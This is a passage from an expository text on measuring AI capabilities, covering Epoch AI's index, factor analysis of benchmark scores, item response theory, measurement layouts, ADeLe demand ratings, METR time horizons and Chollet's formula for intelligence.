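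Epoch AI also warns that developers may tune their models for particular benchmarks, in which case the index overestimates those models. It says there is some evidence that developers tune models with public weights more aggressively. Developers may also publish only flattering scores. Epoch AI reduces this second problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but a tuned model would do well on those tests too.

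Another weakness, which system C illustrated, is that models from different years share few benchmarks, so the estimated distance between them depends on the models that link the two sets of benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, describes an example from Anthropic, which adapted the published code and used it with about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the two bodies of data, so nobody can compare Anthropic's internal values directly with the public ones.

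Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest value on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. This is good evidence that the leading models' scores have climbed faster. It is less clear that capability is growing more than twice as fast, because the size of a point depends on the S-shaped curve in the equation. With a different curve, the same scores could give a different ratio between the two rates.

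A high index value also does not show that a model is good enough for a given job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two named in the title, which led the index at the time. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

### What a general factor shows

The single number in the index resembles the general factor that Spearman proposed for people. Researchers use factor analysis, which grew out of his work, to estimate how many unobserved quantities are needed to explain the correlations among test scores.

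In the simplest case, a single factor, g, influences scores on all the tests, and each test has a loading that says how closely it follows g. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If tests of mathematics, coding and law have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their correlations should be 0.72 for mathematics and coding, 0.63 for mathematics and law, and 0.56 for coding and law. Three tests are a weak check on this theory because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. With six tests, six loadings have to reproduce fifteen correlations, so the data can show that a single factor doesn't explain them.

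Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Several research groups have found that a few factors, often with one dominant, account for most of this pattern.

A general factor shows that scores rise and fall together across systems, but not why. Suppose fifty companies each write a separate routine for every test, and the richer companies write better routines. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though no routine helps with more than one test. Shared training data could have a similar effect if the same large collections of text contain material close to many benchmarks and some models have learned more of it. The factor also describes differences between systems, not the workings of any one of them. If every system had the same excellent general ability, the scores would hardly vary and the analysis would find no general factor.

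Model size is the most obvious common cause of the correlations between scores. Age plays a similar role in children. Among children aged four to fourteen, scores in arithmetic, vocabulary and the long jump all correlate, and the general factor is mostly age. The factor reflects a real difference, since older children are better at all three, but it doesn't show that arithmetic and jumping depend on a single ability.

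According to Kearns, the estimates of "capability" turned out to measure mostly model size because researchers applied psychologists' factor analysis to language models without accounting for size. Psychologists could ignore size because human abilities follow no equivalent of the scaling laws, which relate a language model's performance to its number of parameters. Computer scientists have tried a different method, known as observational scaling laws, which compresses many benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses these to predict other scores. Kearns finds that the largest of these numbers is again a stand-in for size. The compression also makes no allowance for measurement error, so it fits the quirks of the benchmarks used.

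In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, the number of parameters influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. Measurement error accounts for the remaining variation in scores. Kearns fitted the model to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The dominant factor that had reflected model size disappeared, and the structured model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis after he adjusted for its complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks it had not been fitted to more accurately than the observational scaling laws did.

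The result is a strong reason to check for size before interpreting a general factor as reasoning ability. It does not mean that evaluators should subtract size from ability. If a larger network reasons better because it is larger, the improvement is real, which is why Kearns's model lets size raise capability. The method is hard to apply to closed models because their developers often keep parameter counts secret. Size is also only one of the common causes. Two models of equal size can differ greatly in the quality of their data and in how hard their developers prepared them for tests.

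### How much the developer matters

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined more of these causes together, using more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They first compared six accounts of what underlies the models' answers on the leaderboard's six benchmarks. The table gives two measures for each account. Misfit is a standard index of how badly the account reproduces the correlations between items, so lower is better. Prediction is the chance that the account ranks a correct held-out answer above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.50.

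| Assumed structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

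Hardy and colleagues favour a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors. The most flexible structure reproduces the correlations slightly better but predicts held-out answers much worse, which suggests that it has fitted noise in the sample. The structure in the top row, which has no general factor, predicts held-out answers as well as the favoured one, because the general factor adds little to the prediction once a model's results on the rest of a benchmark are known. The evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations between benchmarks, which unrelated factors cannot explain.

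None of the six structures fully explained the data. Some items remained correlated after Hardy and colleagues accounted for every factor, which violates the assumption that answers are otherwise independent. For example, two near-identical questions count as two pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. Similarly, many of the 4,000 entries in the table are modified copies or mixtures of a few original models, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,000 independent systems.

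Hardy and colleagues then divided up the variation in scores. About 40% was linked to model size. The contributor, roughly whoever submitted the model, accounted for about 9%, more than the model's architecture or the way its developers had adapted it for use. This makes the contributor a useful warning sign when two models have similar scores. But the contributor's share also reflects differences in training, poor documentation and whether a model was later withdrawn, so it doesn't measure developer effort, and they say it should not be read as the causal effect of a person. The share might be quite different among the leading companies' closed models, which the leaderboard does not cover.

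Correcting for such differences afterwards is hard when nobody knows what each contributor did. An evaluator can instead try to even them out before the test by giving all the models the same practice.

The general factor did follow size very consistently. Hardy and colleagues scored this consistency from 0 to 1, where a low value means that the effect of size varies a lot with things like the benchmark and the contributor. The value was 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for the general factor. This makes the general factor a better basis for scaling laws than raw scores. It also fits Kearns's suspicion that much of what such factors capture is size.

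### Several abilities at once

If one number is too few, the equation can hold more. In multidimensional item response theory, each system has several abilities and each item has a weight for each of them. With two abilities:

P(correct) = σ(α(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b))

The weights k₁ and k₂ measure how much the item draws on each ability. Because the equation adds the two abilities, a high level of one can make up for a low level of the other. This assumption is reasonable for many items but wrong for a physics problem written in Finnish, because a reader who knows no Finnish can't solve it, however much physics they know.

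*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, uses this approach to check what benchmarks measure. Ai2 analysed the answers of 100 open models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety. The program found two main dimensions, which matched reasoning and safety, although it had no information about each benchmark's purpose. It found them again when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

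Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but two safety benchmarks did not. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. One of its questions describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi through an app, and the model has to work out from the evidence which of them struggles with the app. BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and −0.06 with the safety dimension. WMDP asks about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and Ai2 counted refusal or ignorance as the desired result. WMDP scores correlated at −0.89 with reasoning, so ranking these models' safety by WMDP alone would mostly have put the weakest reasoners at the top.

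Ai2 infers that a low BBQ score may reflect poor reasoning more than prejudice. The taxi question makes this plausible, but the correlation alone cannot establish it. Larger and newer models may both reason better and have had more training against stereotypes, so BBQ and reasoning scores would rise together even if BBQ required little reasoning. To distinguish these explanations, the analysis would have to control for model size and training.

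BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average on each benchmark. The plain average did slightly better, though, at ranking models on randomly chosen new items. Ai2 notes that all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, and that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

When an analysis estimates several abilities, the scores alone don't determine what those abilities are. Suppose it finds one dimension for mathematics and another for language. One dimension for the total of the two and another for the difference between them would fit the data equally well, because the predictions would be identical. Researchers need extra assumptions to decide which pair is real.

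A summer 2026 extension of the Epoch index shows how much those assumptions can matter. Its researchers wanted to measure people on the same scale as models, but a single score could not capture both. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern. The researchers therefore gave each test-taker separate scores for four abilities, which they named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering tests.

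Only 6% of the cells in their table had a score, or about six for each test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs of the program produced different sets of abilities. The researchers then required experts to be rated at least as high as less skilled people on every ability, and favored estimates in which each new release in a family of models was better than the one before. With these two assumptions, every run produced the same four abilities, and the four-ability version predicted omitted scores much better than a single number did.

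Even so, the ten final runs did not all place people at the same level. In six, the best models had probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence but not the experts. In the other four, they were still below the average person. All ten runs fit the scores equally well. The second assumption also limits what the result can show, because when a recent model has few scores, part of its estimated improvement over the previous release comes from the researchers' expectation that it would improve.

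### Prediction as the test of an estimate

So far each method has had its own standard of success, which makes the methods hard to compare. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) propose judging them all by how well their estimates of ability predict results on other tasks. They ran 65 models on all 109,564 items of 163 tasks, so no scores are missing. Their equation gives each model a general ability that affects its results on every item, plus several narrower abilities whose weights vary from item to item.

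They fitted it to 55 of the models and treated the other ten as newcomers. For each newcomer, the program chose a few items one at a time, each based on the previous answers, and used the results to predict the newcomer's scores on 112 tasks it had not taken. The predictions were off by less than seven percentage points on average after 16 items, and by less than six after 128. When the program also accounted for how much text each item required, it reached an average error of seven points with 22,000 tokens (word fragments used to measure text) instead of 141,000.

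This is impressive evidence that a few numbers can summarise how these models differ, although the main analysis left out models trained to reason at length before answering. The 112 tasks were new to the ten added models, but the other 55 had already taken them, and the difficulties and weights came from their answers. The experiment therefore shows that an evaluator can predict how a new model will do on tasks that other models have already attempted. For work that no system has attempted, a company would need to estimate the difficulty in another way, for example from a description of what the work demands.

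## Estimating ability from what each task demands

In item response theory, evaluators estimate how hard an item is from the results of systems that have already attempted it. They can instead read each item, describe how much of each ability it requires (its demand for that ability), and then find the ability levels that best explain one system's successes and failures.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare the idea to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85% of their attempts is not much use, because the bar may have been low. But anyone who knows that the athlete's limit is two metres can predict failure at three, without seeing other athletes' results. Testing a new model doesn't change an estimate of this kind, though it can change values on Epoch AI's index. The estimate also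 applies to tasks that no system has attempted, as long as someone can rate their demands.

### Measurement layouts

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the approach a general form called a measurement layout. This is a diagram of everything that might affect success, with a formula for each link.

The evaluator starts by listing the features that make an item harder, such as the distance to a reward. Each feature places a demand on an ability whose level is unknown. The ability and the demand have the same units, so if the demand is a distance, navigation ability is also a distance. Subtracting the demand from the ability gives a margin. The logistic function σ, the S-shaped curve used in the Rasch model, turns the margin into a probability, which is 50% when the margin is zero. Another formula combines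 the probabilities for each ability into a chance of success on the whole item. The layout can also include biases, such as a preference for turning right, and a noise level for results that nothing else explains.

So far this predicts results from abilities. The evaluator needs the reverse, which comes from Bayes' theorem:

P(abilities | results) ∝ P(results | abilities) × P(abilities)

The last term is what the evaluator assumed before the test, for example that every level in the possible range was equally likely. A program then searches for combinations of levels that fit the results and reports a range for each ability.

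Suppose a robot has to watch someone hide a ball and then fetch it. Each test has a memory demand *m* and a navigation demand *n*, and each demand is either 1 (easy) or 5 (hard). The robot needs both abilities, so the layout multiplies the two probabilities, where M and N are the robot's memory and navigation abilities:

P(success) = σ(M − m) × σ(N − n)

The robot succeeds about half the time. It might have weak memory (M = 3, N = 8) or weak navigation (M = 8, N = 3).

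| Test | Success if memory is weak | Success if navigation is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to remember, easy to reach | 88% | 88% |
| Hard to remember, easy to reach | 12% | 84% |
| Easy to remember, hard to reach | 84% | 12% |
| Hard to remember, hard to reach | 11% | 11% |

Both explanations predict an average of 49%, so neither the overall score nor a failure on the hardest tests can separate them. But suppose the robot fails a test that is hard only for memory and passes one that is hard only for navigation. The chance of both results is 0.88 × 0.84, or 74%, if memory is weak, and 0.16 × 0.12, or about 2%, if navigation is weak. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that memory is the weakness is now 97%. Two results are enough here only because the example allows just two explanations. With a real layout, evaluators consider every combination of levels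 and need far more tests.

Burden and colleagues applied a layout like this to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition for programs that steer an agent through a simulated arena to a reward. They knew nothing about how the entrants worked. They used results from 69 simple tests and recorded the reward's size, its distance, whether it was behind the agent, and whether it was to the left or right. The formula for navigation was

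P(reaching the reward) = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + bias × side)

Here "behind" is 1 for a reward behind the agent, ½ for one beside it and 0 for one in front, so a reward behind the agent counts as 1.5 times its actual distance. "Side" is 1 for right, −1 for left and 0 for straight ahead. A similar formula compared visual ability with how small the reward was. The layout multiplied the two probabilities because navigating well doesn't help an agent that cannot see the reward.

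Two entrants, Juohmaru and daydayup, passed 54% and 52% of the tests. Their navigation abilities were estimated at 2.5 and 3.5 using the layout, on a scale up to 5.3. However, both estimates had standard deviations above 1, so 69 tests were too few to be confident of the difference.

The researchers also set aside a fifth of the tests and predicted their results from the rest. The layout predicted better than an entrant's average score when that average was between 20% and 70%. The formulas may explain why it predicted poorly for the strongest entrants. The ability scales stop at the hardest demand, so even an entrant at the top of both scales has a margin of zero on the smallest, most distant reward. The formulas then give that entrant a 25% chance of passing, although the best entrants passed 99% of the tests.

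Nobody knew the entrants' true abilities, so Burden and colleagues ran a second study with 30 simulated agents. One team gave the agents abilities and weaknesses, and another team tried to infer these from the agents' results on tests of object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The second team described about three-quarters of the agents correctly. It missed the "fraudsters", which lacked object permanence but used tricks such as going to where they had last seen the reward. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tests with cups. A layout can identify only the explanations that its designer has included, and this one had no feature for the type of test, so the team attributed the agent's other failures to a general lack of object permanence.

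### When one ability can make up for another

The robot's formula multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that good navigation cannot make up for a bad memory. Another formula might average the margins instead. When the robot with a weak memory faces a ball that is hard to remember but easy to reach, its margins are −2 for memory and 7 for navigation. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 12% chance of success, while averaging the margins gives 2.5, or a 92% chance.

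The choice of formula also affects what an evaluator can learn. Under the averaging formula, tests that need both abilities reveal only the total of the two, so running more of these tests would not show which ability was weak.

Prunty and colleagues use a formula that covers the whole range between these assumptions. If an item calls on K abilities with margins m<sub>k</sub>, the chance of success is σ(z), where

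z = α − (1/τ) ln( (1/K) Σ e<sup>−τm<sub>k</sub></sup> )

The constant α sets the general level of success. When τ is close to zero, the formula averages the margins, and when τ is large, only the weakest ability counts. With τ = 1 and α = 0, the robot's chance is 21%.

Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 after simulating 20 agents with known abilities and trying to recover those abilities from the results. Averaging did worst on the abilities that nearly every item required. The correlation between true and estimated language levels, for example, was 0.67 with averaging and 0.90 with τ = 1. But each test used the same formula to generate the results and to estimate abilities from them. The simulation therefore shows which formula makes abilities easiest to estimate, and the researchers acknowledge that real systems may follow a different one.

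### Eighteen scales for language models

A program can measure some task demands, such as the distance to a reward, but the amount of reasoning an exam question requires has to be judged. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and used a language model, GPT-4o, to rate each one on 18 scales. They call the result ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

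Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday facts. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it, two things that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

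For each scale, GPT-4o received the question and a rubric that described levels 0 to 5 with three examples of each. It reasoned step by step before giving a whole-number rating. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. On every scale, Zhou and colleagues intended each level to be manageable for about a tenth as many people as the level below.

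Rating each question on separate scales helps distinguish knowledge from reasoning. A question about an obscure chemical, for example, could rate 4 for natural science and 1 for logic. To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, the researchers also discarded any question that rated higher on another scale than on the natural science scale. This left 3,785 questions for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. They fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level of natural science and took the point where the curve crossed 50%, level 4.3, as its ability.

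The model's average on these questions was 62%. If an evaluator repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

The separation is only partial. A question that rates 4 for both natural science and logic counts towards both abilities, so a model that knows the science but reasons badly also gets a lower knowledge score. A measurement layout, which estimates all the abilities together, could in principle attribute such failures to the right ability more accurately. Still, the ability profiles of the 15 models tested differ in a sensible way. Knowledge abilities mostly increased with model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering gained most in logic, quantitative reasoning and picking out relevant information. They also gained in social understanding, though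 only about 300 questions tested that.

*Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) argues that it resolves the debate over whether AI can reason, because the conflicting claims came from tests with very different demands. Microsoft's *ADeLe* adds that the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding "reasoning" test and below 15% on a demanding one. Demands can explain why the scores differ, but not how a model got its right answers. The ConceptARC experiments showed that some correct answers come from rules nobody intended.

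### How well the ratings predict success

To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor for each model. The predictor used a question's demand ratings and guessability to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. They compared it with a small Llama model trained to make the same prediction from the question's text.

The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones. Ranking is the chance that the predictor assigns a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.50. Error is the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual success rates.

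| Questions to predict | Ranking, demand ratings | Ranking, trained Llama | Error, demand ratings | Error, trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 7.5 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 3.7 | 12.1 |

On new tasks, the ratings are only slightly better at identifying which questions a model will get right, but the probabilities they produce are much more accurate. The ratings work less well for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study. The ranking score for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while the score for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for o1.

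Microsoft reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for models like GPT-4o. This may be the 0.88 ranking figure for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions and does not apply to new tasks.

These findings support the demand ratings more directly than the ability profiles, because the predictor never used the profiles. It learned each model's pattern of success from thousands of that model's own results. The findings also give little reason to believe in 18 separate abilities, since a predictor with only six of the scales did nearly as well.

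### From test questions to jobs

Prunty and colleagues combined the two methods. They wrote 18 new scales for abilities used at work, had language models rate 19,535 benchmark questions, and used a measurement layout to estimate the abilities of six models from Google and OpenAI.

The researchers reduced the 18 abilities to eight. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated the questions independently, and their ratings hardly agreed at all on attention and inhibitory control or on prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both scales. They merged the other 16 because questions that demanded one ability often demanded several others.

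All six models had similarly shaped profiles. On a logarithmic scale, semantic memory (knowledge of facts and concepts) was the strongest ability on average at 5.6, and object permanence was the weakest at 0.3. The models' accuracy differed much less, at 59% on questions that required semantic memory and 46% on those that required object permanence. Much of the gap in the profile therefore depends on the layout's assumptions about which ability limits success on each question.

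The study also found that a single system's relative strengths can be estimated from its results, but its overall level cannot. As with the Rasch model, the zero point is arbitrary, since adding one to every ability changes no prediction if α falls by one. The correlation between simulated agents' true and estimated overall levels was 0.12 when the researchers gave each agent its own α, and 0.98 when all the agents shared one. Comparing overall levels therefore required either results from several systems or an assumed value for α, and this requirement makes the method less independent of other test-takers.

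To find out what jobs require, Prunty and colleagues surveyed 410 employees in six fields, from warehouse work to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities the robot would need most. Planning, semantic memory, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to carry out a practised task) ranked highest for almost every activity.

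A model's suitability for an activity is then the geometric average of its abilities, weighted by these points. A geometric average penalises a weak ability more than an ordinary average would. But the points measure how important each ability is relative to the others, not how much of it the activity requires. Memory may matter most in a job that needs only an ordinary memory. The score can help a company choose where to run a trial, as the researchers intend, but it cannot predict whether the model would do the job well.

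### Human working time as a single demand

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, uses just one demand, the time a skilled person needs to finish the task. Its tasks are mostly in software, and for many of them it timed people doing the work. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task on which it has a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to human time, not to how long the model can work, and it does not mean that the model reliably completes two-hour tasks. The task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time is several times shorter.

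In March 2025 METR estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 it estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 6 to 98 hours. The range was so wide because METR had few tasks that the model could not do. Leading models have improved considerably since then, which makes the problem worse. When most of the tasks are too short to challenge a model, they can show that its horizon is long but can't measure it precisely.

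Time is easy to understand and doesn't depend on a rater's opinion of what a task requires. But a task can take a long time either because it is difficult or because there is a lot of it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten simple additions that count as correct only if every answer is right. This is harder than one addition but needs no more skill with numbers. ADeLe therefore treats time as one of 18 scales. A time horizon is a useful summary for deciding how much work to delegate, but it doesn't show where a system is weak.

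### Whether the ratings are right

Five people checked GPT-4o's ratings for ADeLe on 50 questions per scale. GPT-4o's agreement with the ratings they settled on after discussion averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Before the discussion, agreement among the five people averaged 0.83. All five were co-authors of the study, so outsiders who had only the rubrics might agree less.

It is also easier for raters to give close ratings than to put questions in the same order of difficulty. Even on the scales that Prunty and colleagues kept, the two raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of the questions, but the correlation between their ratings was sometimes as low as 0.38.

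Prunty and colleagues argue that using a language model to judge what is demanding for language models is not circular, because the rater only applies a rubric that people wrote. That is a fair answer as long as the rater identifies everything a question requires. In ADeLe, the rater, GPT-4o, was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. This may be a coincidence, since Llama 3.1 405B's results were almost as easy to predict, but ratings from a different model would be a useful check.

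Even a correct rating of what a question demands from people could be a poor guide to what makes it hard for a machine. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they thought these human abilities reveal little about AI systems, but Prunty and colleagues included working memory. A partial test of whether a scale suits machines is whether their success falls as the rated demand rises. In ADeLe, success fell steeply as the demand for attention rose but much more gradually for knowledge of social science, so the scales probably do not all suit machines equally well.

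### When a tendency looks like an ability

Because a propensity such as risk aversion can be too strong as well as too weak, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each item a band of suitable levels, from l to u:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

θ is the strength of the system's propensity, *a* sets how sharply success falls at the edges, and A makes the highest probability 1. Suppose a system can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very timid system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both fail.

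The width of the band depends on the item. A system that slightly prefers red will wrongly choose a red pot with $100 over a blue pot with $101, but will choose the blue pot if it contains $200.

If u is so high that no system exceeds it, the last factor is always close to 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary one for an ability. Evaluators can therefore mistake a propensity for an ability when every item in a test penalises the same extreme. For example, if the cautious answer is correct on every item, a system that is cautious about everything appears to have good judgement.

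The same thing could have happened in the Animal-AI tests. If every reward had been on the right, the layout could have estimated only the sum of navigation ability and rightward bias. Because rewards appeared on both sides, it could attribute some of an entrant's failures to bias. For the entrant Thursday, which passed 30% of the tests, it estimated a strong rightward bias of 1.14, though the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.76.

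ADeLe has no scale for propensities and marks each answer as a success or a failure. A model that declined to answer whenever it was unsure would probably get lower knowledge scores than an equally knowledgeable model that always guessed. An evaluator could check for this effect by instructing both models to answer every question.

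## Chollet's formula for ability net of prior knowledge and practice

Two models can answer the same questions correctly, one by working out the answers and the other because its developers trained it on ten thousand similar questions. Item response theory and demand ratings would give both models the same ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet tries to distinguish them by defining a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a chosen range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how far it had to generalize.

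Informally, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar amounts of practice on tasks that neither knew about in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests Chollet built on this idea, still uses this definition. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that learns as efficiently as people do.

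### How developers buy skill

Chollet says that developers can use unlimited priors or training data to produce skill, as they did with Deep Blue's built-in rules and OpenAI Five's thousands of years of play. Adding more of either can keep raising the score without making the system any better at handling anything unfamiliar.

Developers usually answer this worry by testing on new items, which measures system-centric generalization, or success in situations that the system itself has not met. For example, a researcher might train a program to recognise cats and then test it on photographs held back from training. But if the researcher knew that cats can appear anywhere in a photograph, and built the program to treat a shifted image as the same image, the program will recognise a cat in a corner even if every cat in its training photographs sat in the middle. This counts as system-centric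 generalization, although the researcher supplied the knowledge that a cat's position doesn't matter.

Developer-aware generalization excludes such successes because it requires the situation to be new to the developers too. Sanghi and Dowe's program, whose designers knew which types of IQ question to expect, did well by the system-centric standard but much worse by this one. The stricter standard is harder to apply because an evaluator has to find out what the developers knew.

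### Information as the length of a program

Chollet uses algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, to measure how much of a solution a system already had and how much it got from practice. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols *s*, written H(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *s* on a fixed universal computer, an idealised machine that can run any program.

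A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will print it.

Relative complexity, H(*s₁* | *s₂*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *s₁* given *s₂* as input. The corrected edition of a novel has high complexity on its own but low complexity relative to the first edition, because the program only has to contain the corrections. The drop from H(*s₁*) to H(*s₁* | *s₂*) measures how much information *s₂* contains about *s₁*.

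### Priors, experience and difficulty

Chollet separates an intelligent system from the programs it produces. When engineers train a neural network to play chess, for example, the training procedure is the system and the trained network is the program. During practice, the task presents situations, the current program responds, and the system uses the feedback to revise the program. The evaluator then freezes the program and scores it on further situations.

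In these definitions, *Sol* is the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill in the evaluation. *TrainSol* is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice situations. IS₀ is the system's complete state before practice, and IS<sub>t</sub> is its state at step *t*. A curriculum is the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through.

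Priors are the share of the solution that the system's initial state already explains:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

If the solution takes 100 bits to describe from scratch but only 10 bits given the initial system, then P is 0.9. Knowledge unrelated to the task doesn't raise P, because it doesn't shorten the description.

Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during practice, added up over all the steps:

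E = (1 / H(Sol)) × Σ<sub>t</sub> [H(Sol | IS<sub>t</sub>) − H(Sol | IS<sub>t</sub>, data<sub>t</sub>)]

Here data<sub>t</sub> is the situation, response and feedback at step *t*. The expression in square brackets measures the information in those data about the solution that the system doesn't already have at that step, so data that repeat what it has learned add nothing.

Developer-aware generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the practice solution nor the initial system explains:

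GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

If the simplest program that succeeds in practice also succeeds in the evaluation, GD is practically zero and the task cannot reveal any intelligence. If neither the practice solution nor the initial system helps describe the evaluation solution, GD is 1. Removing IS₀ from the formula gives the ordinary, system-centric version of difficulty, which ignores whatever the developers built in.

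### The formula

The intelligence of a system IS over a scope of tasks is

I<sub>IS, scope</sub> = Avg<sub>T ∈ scope</sub> [ ω<sub>T</sub> · θ<sub>T</sub> · Σ<sub>C ∈ Cur(T)</sub> p<sub>C</sub> · GD<sub>IS,T,C</sub> / (P<sub>IS,T</sub> + E<sub>IS,T,C</sub>) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T, scope | One task, and the range of tasks over which the evaluator averages |
| θ<sub>T</sub> | The level of skill that the system has to reach on task T |
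| ω<sub>T</sub> | The value that people place on skill at T, scaled so that different tasks are comparable |
| C, Cur(T) | One curriculum, and the set of all curricula that bring the system to the required skill |
| p<sub>C</sub> | The probability that the system receives curriculum C |
| GD<sub>IS,T,C</sub> | Developer-aware generalization difficulty |
| P<sub>IS,T</sub> | Priors |
| E<sub>IS,T,C</sub> | Experience |

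Each task therefore contributes the value of the skill, multiplied by the difficulty and divided by the sum of priors and experience. Curricula on which the system fails contribute nothing. Weighting by p<sub>C</sub> prevents one lucky curriculum from determining the score.

In a second version, Chollet replaces the required skill with the highest skill the system can reach. He calls intelligence a "conversion rate" between the information a system has about some situations and its ability to deal with other situations. Neither version counts computing time, energy or the risks a system takes while learning, though he notes that evaluators may want to include them.

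### Three systems on one task

Suppose three systems receive the same curriculum for a single task with a value (ω<sub>T</sub> · θ<sub>T</sub>) of 1. All three reach the required skill, so an ordinary benchmark cannot distinguish them.

| System | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Calculation | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | 0.1 short of complete: 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.1) | 0.05 |
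| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.9) | 0.6 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.9) | 0.3 |

The slow learner's experience can be 1.9, more than the whole solution, because E measures the information the system receives, whether or not the system keeps it. Suppose the solution takes 100 bits and both learners start with 10 of them. The curriculum presents the missing 90 bits three times. The fast learner keeps all 90 at the first showing, so the later showings add nothing and its experience is 90 bits, or 0.9. The slow learner keeps nothing the first time, so the second showing counts as another 90 bits. It keeps 80 of those, so the third showing adds only the remaining 10. Its total is 90 + 90 + 10 = 190 bits, or 1.9.

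Practice can supply 90 bits while 60 bits of the solution still count as generalization, because difficulty depends on the shortest program that handles the practice, and this program can leave out much of what the practice material contains. For example, a practice sheet for a card game might print all the rules but set exercises that need only a few. The shortest program for the exercises omits the other rules, even though a learner has read them.

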